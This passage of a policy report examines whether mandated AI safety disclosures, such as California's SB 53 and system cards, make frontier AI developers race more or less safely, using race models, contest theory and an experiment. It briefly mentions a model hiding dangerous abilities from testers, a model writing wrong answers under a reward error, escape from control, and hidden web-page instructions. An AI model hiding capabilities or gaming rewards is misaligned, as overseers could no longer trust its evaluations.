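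Evidence that disclosure makes firms hurry is weaker. Firms may have done more R&D after the patent law because they were racing each other, or because they found more ideas to build on. Drug development was slower after the 2017 rule. None of these studies isolates what happens when a company learns that a rival is close to finishing, which is the situation formal models of technology races describe.

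### What carries over to safety information

Drug failures are a good comparison for hazards that all developers of a technology share. If an AI developer publishes a test in which its model learned to hide dangerous abilities from testers, other developers using the same training method have good reason to check their own models. Krieger's results suggest that companies take such warnings seriously even from competitors, since drug companies reacted most to failures of drugs like their own.

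Drug companies may have a stronger reason than AI developers to act on the warning, though. A drug that doesn't work is unlikely to win approval, so a company that keeps developing it will probably lose its money. In the United States, an AI developer usually doesn't need approval to release a model. If the hazard mostly threatens people other than its customers, the developer might keep selling the model and earn almost as much. So a published hazard is less likely than a failed drug trial to make rivals stop, unless they face legal liability or unhappy customers.

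Copying is also less of a problem when firms copy a safeguard. An inventor loses sales if a competitor copies its product, but a developer may be glad if competitors copy a test that prevents an accident, since an accident at one company could damage trust in all of them. The developer's main loss is that it paid for the test and its competitors didn't.

That cost creates the same temptation to wait as in drug trials. If a law made developers publish their safety tests without requiring them to do any, a developer might leave an expensive test to its rivals and read the result, which would slow research on shared hazards. But a developer might also delay training a risky model until others had published what went wrong with theirs, which would make everyone safer. The drug studies can't show which is more likely, because a drug trial is part of both developing and testing the product, so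 companies that wait delay both.

A safety report may also describe how capable a model is, which is closer to news that a rival has succeeded. Evidence from drugs and patents suggests that firms using similar methods will often be encouraged by this and build on it. The report might therefore help competitors avoid a hazard while giving them a reason to invest more in the technology that produced the hazard.

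Differences in timing and in the number of firms further limit the comparison. The patent office waits 18 months to publish and the drug register allows a year, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its model. A report released with the model gives rivals much fresher information. The studies also average over thousands of projects or firms, many of them small, whereas only a few large companies develop frontier AI. The European result that small firms lose ground is weak evidence of how those few companies will treat each other, although it is relevant to newcomers if the same rules apply to them.

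## Does knowing where rivals stand make a technology race safer or more dangerous?

A company that learns a rival is close to finishing can speed up its own work by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and finds that the race usually becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Later work shows that this result can reverse. The result also covers only what teams know about ability, whereas a law might make companies publish their precautions too.

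### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each team starts with a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk because those teams never finish their AIs.

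A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Between companies, enmity might stand for how much of the profit goes to the winner.

Suppose two teams know that their abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, a gap (g) of 0.2, and that their enmity (e) is 0.5. The leader's safety level is g/e = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. To beat that score, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth about 0.2 to it. If the laggard lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety further.

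If the leader were any safer, the laggard would overtake it. For example, if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the laggard, and losing only 0.3. More generally, the laggard must go g below the leader's safety level to win. If the leader's level is s, winning is worth s − g to the laggard and losing is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = g/e, the same formula Armstrong and colleagues give, so the leader takes full precautions once the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

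### What each team knows

The example assumes that both teams know both abilities. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own ability and teams that know neither their own ability nor their rivals'.

If two teams know nothing about either's ability, abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would win one percentage point more often. Each extra win would be worth about 0.5, so the team would gain 0.005. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which would lose it 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team cuts further.

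A team that knows only its own ability takes more risk when it is weak, because it expects to be behind. With one rival, a team of ability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team with an ability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and one with an ability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger team wins, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak.

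When both abilities are public, the danger comes from close races, including those between two strong teams. Close races are much more common than races between two weak teams. The chance that the teams are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%, while the chance that both are in the bottom tenth is 1%.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in the 2013 report. When the maximum ability is higher, ability counts for more in the race, because cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score.

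| Maximum ability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own ability | Both know both abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a law can't remove a team's knowledge of its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers that have since trained and tested a series of models know far more about their own capability. For them, a disclosure law would mostly make private knowledge public, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

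When teams know each other's abilities, adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the top two in a larger group are usually closer in ability. With a maximum ability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

### When publishing abilities makes the race safer

In the last row of the table, where enmity is low and ability matters little compared with corner-cutting, publication cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. A weak team that can't see its rival cuts corners in case the race is close. If it could see that the rival was well ahead, it would have no reason to cut corners, and the leader could take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.5 between the teams is enough for this to happen.

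Luck can also reverse the result. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption in a similar model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. The model includes decisiveness, a measure of how reliably a better score wins. If two equally able states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at a decisiveness of 1, but to 88% at a decisiveness of 20.

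In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and abilities up to 1.44, public abilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above it. Lower decisiveness means luck matters more, so cutting corners helps less. States that can see they are close then become much more careful. Weak states that can't see their rival respond less, because they expect to be well behind and still want to catch up. When the best score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% whether abilities are public or private. So with these numbers, publishing abilities might make little difference even in very decisive races.

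Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra effort would get them. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about abilities is safer early on or in a new field, and that secrecy is safer near the end or when a technology improves on an existing one. A permanent legal duty to publish would therefore suit the early stage of a race better than the end.

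It's hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Training larger versions of models that already work looks like the kind of predictable improvement that Emery-Xu and colleagues associate with high decisiveness, while a race that depends on a new idea would be less decisive. Developers who wrongly think a small lead will settle the race will cut corners as if it would, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could lead to this.

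Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States raced to build missiles because it feared it was far behind the Soviet Union and had no reliable figures. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But it also hurried when Soviet progress was visible to everyone, launching its own satellite four months after Sputnik. These examples are suggestive, but they mostly show states spending more and working faster rather than taking fewer precautions, and the researchers chose them to illustrate their model, not to test it.

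Other features of the race affect the danger regardless of what the teams know. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that every team takes fewer precautions if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as it could if several AI companies release powerful models. Each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology before catching up. So telling laggards how far behind they are may calm some but not others.

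### What a contest organiser would reveal

Someone who offers a prize for a better battery has to decide whether to announce who is ahead. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies contests in which nobody knows at the start whether the project is possible. A rival's progress encourages the others because it suggests that the project can work, but it also shows them that they are behind, and they may stop trying. The paper finds that the chance of success, and how long it takes, depend heavily on what the organiser reveals and when. One way to reveal progress is to give awards for intermediate steps, which show everyone that somebody has taken the step.

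A contest organiser can also keep contestants working by withholding results. Suppose two laboratories each think there is a 50% chance that a battery design is possible and that, if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. Both try once and fail. If the organiser announces this, each laboratory now puts the chance that the design is possible at 20%. If the organiser says nothing, each knows only about its own failure and puts the chance at 33%.

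A laboratory that hears nothing about its rival has to worry that the rival has already won. In a contest where the first to succeed takes a prize of 100, and the two split it if they succeed together, a second attempt by both is worth 7.5 to each laboratory after an announcement that neither has succeeded, but only 6.25 without one. Secrecy helps if the organiser instead divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline, because a second attempt is then worth 10.4.

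*Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) considers an organiser that can't afford a prize large enough to get the work done as fast as possible. The organiser should spend its whole budget and, when the state of the competition changes, announce the change immediately with a probability that rises or stays the same as the contest goes on.

These organisers want contestants to work hard, so they count it as a loss when a laggard gives up. In a dangerous race it may be a benefit, because the laggard no longer pushes the leader to cut corners. The disclosure policy that produces an invention fastest may therefore be bad for safety.

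### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified AI race for money. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

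The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing early results.

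It isn't surprising that so many players chose Unsafe even at 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, choosing Unsafe once would win a player the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from an even chance to about 57%. The effect barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

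Players responded more strongly to each other's last move. In the main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more aggressive than others from the start. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed significance. The effect is also hard to separate from that of falling behind, since a player could be a step behind only if the rival had chosen Unsafe two more times than the player had.

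Every player could see their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment can't show whether hiding any of these would have made the race safer. The stakes were also small. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

### Visible safeguards and mutual restraint

If players copy each other, they can copy caution as well as recklessness. A company that would take care if its rivals did may only need to see that they are. A company that would rather cut corners while its rivals stay careful needs a further reason to hold back, such as the threat of retaliation. Visible safeguards could help in both cases, much as visible prices helped the concrete producers stop undercutting each other.

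When the two teams with abilities of 0.8 and 0.6 race, the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and there would be no risk of disaster. Both would be better off, with the leader getting 1 and the laggard 0.5. The leader has no reason to break such an arrangement, but the laggard does, because it could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5.

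Now suppose the leader may notice the laggard's cut in precautions in time to respond, in which case both teams go back to racing and the laggard gets 0.2. If the chance of noticing is 50%, cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 to the laggard, the same as keeping to full precautions. Above 50%, the laggard does better by staying safe. The original model leaves this out because each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the other's choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from a race to the bottom, and note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such agreements need.

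Checking that rivals follow safeguards is probably harder than checking their prices. The Danish authorities collected actual invoices, but a company can publish a safety rule without following it. Rivals may not discover a skipped test for months, and by then the company that skipped it may have finished developing the technology.

Retaliation by AI companies could also harm the public, because they might punish a rival by dropping safeguards, whereas concrete producers that punish a rival by cutting prices benefit builders. The equivalent of the accidental price wars Green and Porter described would be AI companies cutting corners because they misjudged a rival. Reliable information about safeguards would reduce these mistakes, but a company would do less harm by complaining publicly or reporting its rival to a regulator than by copying it.

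The case for visible safeguards is still mostly theoretical. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, noting that information can work differently under an agreement because states can make their behaviour depend on what others do. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the things later experiments should test.

### One large prize or many small ones

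Mutual restraint depends on rivals having a later round in which to respond. So far AI companies have competed in many rounds, each selling one model while working on the next. A company that skipped tests for one release could expect its rivals to respond before the next. But some people think the race will end with one prize far larger than the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the claim that the first country to build AI far more capable than people could dominate the others, and the opposing view that spying would make any lead short-lived. The same disagreement applies to companies, whose employees and methods can move to a competitor.

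A large prize weakens restraint even when winning it is uncertain. Suppose that two developers each earn 10 a quarter when both are careful, 14 when one alone cuts corners and 4 when neither is careful. The gain from cutting corners alone is 4 and the quarterly loss if restraint breaks down is 6, so the critical discount factor is 0.40. If cutting corners also adds five percentage points to a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, the gain rises to 54 and the critical discount factor to 0.90.

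Developers as patient as the two concrete producers, with a quarterly discount factor of about 0.98, could hold back if they always noticed each other's lapses. If they had only a 10% chance of noticing, they would need a discount factor of 0.99, so restraint would fail. Seeing each other's safeguards therefore matters more than in an ordinary market when the prize is large but not yet within reach. Once a developer believes that its next model will win the prize, no later punishment can deter it, and the race models describe its behavior better.

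### Publishing abilities and publishing safeguards

In the race models, the danger of too much information comes from teams learning how capable their rivals are. A team uses this to work out how much safety its rival will give up, without ever seeing the rival's precautions. A law that made developers publish only how capable their unreleased models were would provide race intelligence, meaning information about how far ahead the discloser is or how fast it is moving. In a close and decisive race, this could lead both sides to cut corners.

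Restraint depends on knowing whether rivals are keeping up their safeguards. A developer can notice that a rival has stopped running a safety test without knowing which of them is ahead. A law that required developers to publish their safeguards but little about their abilities could, in principle, let them police each other without showing them how close the race was.

In practice, information about a model's safeguards is hard to separate from information about its capabilities. Developers need stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, so a company that announces stricter ones may also reveal that its model has become more dangerous. Outsiders can't judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing something about what the model can do. A developer that learns a competitor is spending months on tests may conclude that it has time to do the same, or that it has a few months to overtake.

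## What do mandated AI safety disclosures tell rival developers?

American state laws mostly limit public disclosure to AI models that have been released. A frontier developer must publish its safety rules and a report on each model it offers to customers, but it reports the risks of models that only its own staff use to the government in confidence. The public documents therefore mostly describe models that competitors can already pay to use.

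### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

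| Document | Who sees it | When | What it must contain | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | At all times; major changes within 30 days, with reasons | How the developer defines dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety |
| Report on a new model | Everyone | By the day of release | Intended uses and restrictions, summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside testers | The same |
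| Incident report | State emergency office | Within 15 days | The date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Everything, except anonymised yearly figures |
| Summary of risks from internal use | State emergency office | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | A summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk | Everything |

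A system card counts as the report on a new model if it contains the required information. Releasing a model means making it available to any third party for use, so a developer that sells a model to a dozen selected companies still has to publish a report. Lending a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as a release.

Nobody outside the company has to check the public documents. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or about whether it follows its own framework. If it redacts something, it has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It also has to keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone.

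A safety framework is more like a Danish concrete producer's list price than its invoices, because it gives the developer's stated rules rather than its actual practice. Rivals can see within 30 days if the developer has loosened those rules, but the framework won't show them if it keeps the rules and quietly skips a test. The report on a new model is closer to actual practice because it must summarise the assessments the company ran. But each company writes its own report, using its own tests and thresholds, so rivals can't easily compare the reports.

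The confidential reports may not be perfectly confidential either. The law exempts them from public-records requests and allows only staff who need to know to see the internal-use reports. But from 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Pooling gives firms little protection when there are five of them rather than hundreds. If the state counts three incidents in a year, a company that reported two of them knows that its rivals had the third. The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so in most years there may be little to count.

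### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The documents it requires developers to publish are much like California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline. Starting in 2028, it will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two states do not (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

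In a version from before its final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let the auditor see the unredacted documents, though the developer could make it read them on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The auditor would then report whether the developer had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and give the reasons for them. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

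This is the nearest thing in American law to the Danish invoices, because it shows rivals what a company did as well as what it promised. But the information comes late, since a developer that skips a test just after one audit might not be found out for more than a year. In the previous section's example, each of two developers could raise its chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 by five percentage points by cutting corners. For both to hold back, they needed a quarterly discount factor of at least 0.90 if they noticed each other's lapses in the same quarter. The minimum rises to 0.95 if they notice one quarter later and 0.98 if they notice four quarters later. An interest rate of 10% a year implies a quarterly discount factor of about 0.98, so in this example a yearly audit is almost too slow to help rivals hold each other to their safeguards.

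European rules give officials more information than the state laws do, and may give rivals less. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties that parts of the EU's AI Act share with the state laws, such as risk assessments, model documentation and incident reports. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. They report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

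### The federal proposals

No federal law yet requires any of this. The leading proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would require developers to publish much the same documents that the states require, report incidents within 72 hours, and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The Department of Commerce would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

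Three of the bill's provisions would change what rivals can see. Commerce would receive an unredacted copy of every public document, so officials could check whether a company had blacked out trade secrets or only embarrassing information. A developer that released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could give its report to Commerce and delay publication until a wider release. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire licensed assessors. The assessors would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed its own rules, and would report to Commerce at least every six months. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the bill would exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests. The most thorough examination of a company's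 safeguards would therefore reach the government but not its competitors.

The bill would also create a public list of large developers, including companies that spend heavily on AI but sell little. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* cites SSI, a start-up worth a reported $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. If such a company trained a model large enough to qualify, its rivals would learn from the list that it had reached that scale, which they might otherwise have to guess.

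On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original would have barred states from imposing new duties in these areas, while the revision would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. It matters a great deal to competitors whether the disclosures on self-improvement would go to the public or only to Commerce, because a company's progress in automating its own research is probably the best available clue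 to how fast its next models will improve.

Other drafts differ mainly in who would receive the information. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and model reports and send incident reports to the Commerce Department. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would instead send the sensitive material to the National Security Agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the agency access to a model before its release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Competitors would not see those plans, which are the kind of information US airlines used to coordinate their fares.

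| Law or bill | Status at the end of November 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit, published with redactions |
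| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days | AI Office sees full reports; outside evaluators in many cases |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Not law, under revision | 72 hours | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest developers |

### Reading a system card as a competitor

Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Much of it reports scores on tests of coding, reasoning and general knowledge. A competitor gains little from these scores, because it can buy access to the model and run many of the same tests the same day. The results on biology and hacking show how capable the model is without its safeguards, and they are harder to reproduce because the public version refuses many dangerous requests.

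The passages on research automation are the most useful for judging Anthropic's speed. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show whether it was close to doing a researcher's job, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months, but they estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In a test of making a piece of code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set of tools, more than twice what it managed with the standard ones.

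Anthropic's researchers believe they are getting about twice as much done, which might make a rival hurry, but their belief is weak evidence of a real gain. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers who thought AI had made them 20% faster had actually worked 19% slower. The model also did far better with better tools, which suggests that a rival should have its own engineers work on tools. This finding is closer to a research result that others can copy, like the successful drug trials that drew more companies into the same approach.

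The card also describes an error in the training data that rewarded wrong answers to some problems. On those problems, the model worked out the right answer, went back and forth in apparent confusion, and then wrote down a different one. Any developer that trains models in a similar way can check its own answer keys for the same mistake. As with a failed drug trial, rivals learn about a hazard they may share but almost nothing about who is ahead.

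Other parts of the card concern only safeguards. They report how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and which of Anthropic's security standards it was released under. A rival can use this information to judge whether it would lose customers by being equally strict. Nothing in the card reveals when the next model will arrive, how much computing power Anthropic used, or how large the model is.

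It isn't clear that California requires companies to disclose what rivals would most value knowing, which is how much their models speed up AI research. The law defines catastrophic risk as mass harm or billion-dollar damage from a model that helps with weapons, commits crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research. A company whose own framework treats faster research as a route to such harm may have to summarise its tests for it, but another company could leave the subject out. The revised FRONTIER Act could require this disclosure, and if the results were made public, rivals would learn more about the race from them than from all the state laws so far.

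### What rivals would learn without the law

Developers also learn about each other from sources other than mandated disclosures. They can use a competitor's released models as paying customers, and independent organisations test those models and publish rankings. Researchers also change employers, and California courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Researchers who move can't lawfully take documents, but they will remember which approaches failed. The press is another source. OpenAI refused to disclose the size and training data of GPT-4 in March 2023, and by July the newsletter SemiAnalysis had published what it claimed were the details.

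Most large developers were publishing safety documents before any law required it. SB 53 itself describes publishing frameworks as an industry practice among major developers, but notes that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law adds little new content for companies that already published long system cards, and more for those that published late or not at all. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, and a similar delay in California would now break the law.

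The bigger change may be in how far rivals can rely on the documents. Before the law, a developer could drop a safety commitment without explanation, or exaggerate how carefully it had tested a model, and risk only its reputation. It now has to give its reasons for a major change, and it risks a penalty if it misleads the public about whether it follows its own rules. A government that punished false price reports gave firms reliable information about each other's prices, which they could not arrange among themselves, and the law may do the same for safeguards. The legislature, by contrast, stated in its findings that greater transparency can advance competition, much as the Danish lawmakers believed. The findings don't mention rivals reading the reports.

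The mandate therefore adds more to rivals' knowledge of each other's safeguards than to their knowledge of each other's capabilities. This is roughly the division that the race models support. But the companies choose how much to put in their system cards, and the law doesn't stop them from publishing a great deal about capability to impress customers and investors.

### What developers hold back

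OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report that it was withholding details because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. This is direct evidence that competition makes developers disclose less, although an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

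Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement, because the 2025 index introduced new criteria and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also shows what information is missing but not why. IBM's high ranking fits the idea that competition matters, since IBM sells mostly to businesses that want documentation and isn't racing to build the most capable model. But the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, that the index scored came in the middle, even though they compete as hard as anyone. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

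The safety laws would do little to raise these scores. Details of computing power and training data are useful to a competitor, but none of the American state laws described here requires a developer to publish them. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a separate law on summaries of training data, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some safety information private. A detailed account of how a company tests whether its model helps with biological weapons could guide someone trying to make one, and a description of the filters that catch such requests could help people get around them. Safety tests are expensive, and a competitor that reads about one can copy it for free. A developer can't charge imitators royalties for using what it publishes in a safety report, as a patent holder can, so it can protect its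 work only by disclosing less.

One objection to broad secrecy is that the developer decides what counts as a trade secret. In California, nobody routinely compares the redacted version with the original. A company could black out a bad test result as commercially sensitive and expect nobody to check unless the state investigated or an employee complained. Letting an auditor or regulator see the full text makes this riskier without showing anything to competitors.

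The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator that access but widen what companies can hide from everyone else. It would let them redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", as well as trade secrets and cybersecurity. These redactions would keep useful details from attackers, but they could also hide much of what a rival would need to tell whether a competitor was keeping up its safeguards. Companies would still be free to advertise how capable their models were.

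## Have AI developers used what they see of each other to hold back or to speed up?

*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. California's disclosure law had by then been in force for eleven months. OpenAI may be exaggerating, since the complaint helps it argue for shared standards, but the complaint suggests that OpenAI had not learned enough from the published documents to match its own caution to its rivals'.

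AI developers have reacted to each other sometimes by promising restraint and sometimes by speeding up. They have mostly responded to accidents, public statements, press reports and each other's products. There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing course because of a legally required safety disclosure.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework of the current kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs around February 2025. The frameworks all tie safeguards in much the same way to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

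AI companies seem to have copied a rival's safety framework once they could see it, but governments were also pushing them to publish frameworks. Britain asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in February 2025. That deadline explains the dates of the later frameworks better than rivalry does. SB 53 later made this existing practice compulsory.

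Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how safety practices also spread through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, rivals can learn what engineers care about from job candidates, without reading a safety report. The evidence is his own account of his company's influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a candidate may praise the practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much it matters to recruits.

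### When a rival's carelessness lowers the bar

Several frameworks contain an adjustment clause, which lets the developer loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones. The reasoning is that if a rival's model will already help someone make a weapon, the developer's own refusal to help protects the public less. The clauses differ in what the developer must see its rivals do before it can do this.

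| Developer and version | What it has to see | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements, if it announces this and stays stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold back from applying some of its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same dangerous help is available elsewhere | In effect, treat its model as less risky, because Meta counts only harms that the model uniquely makes possible |
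| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Its lead over competitors is not significant | Continue development where it would once have paused |

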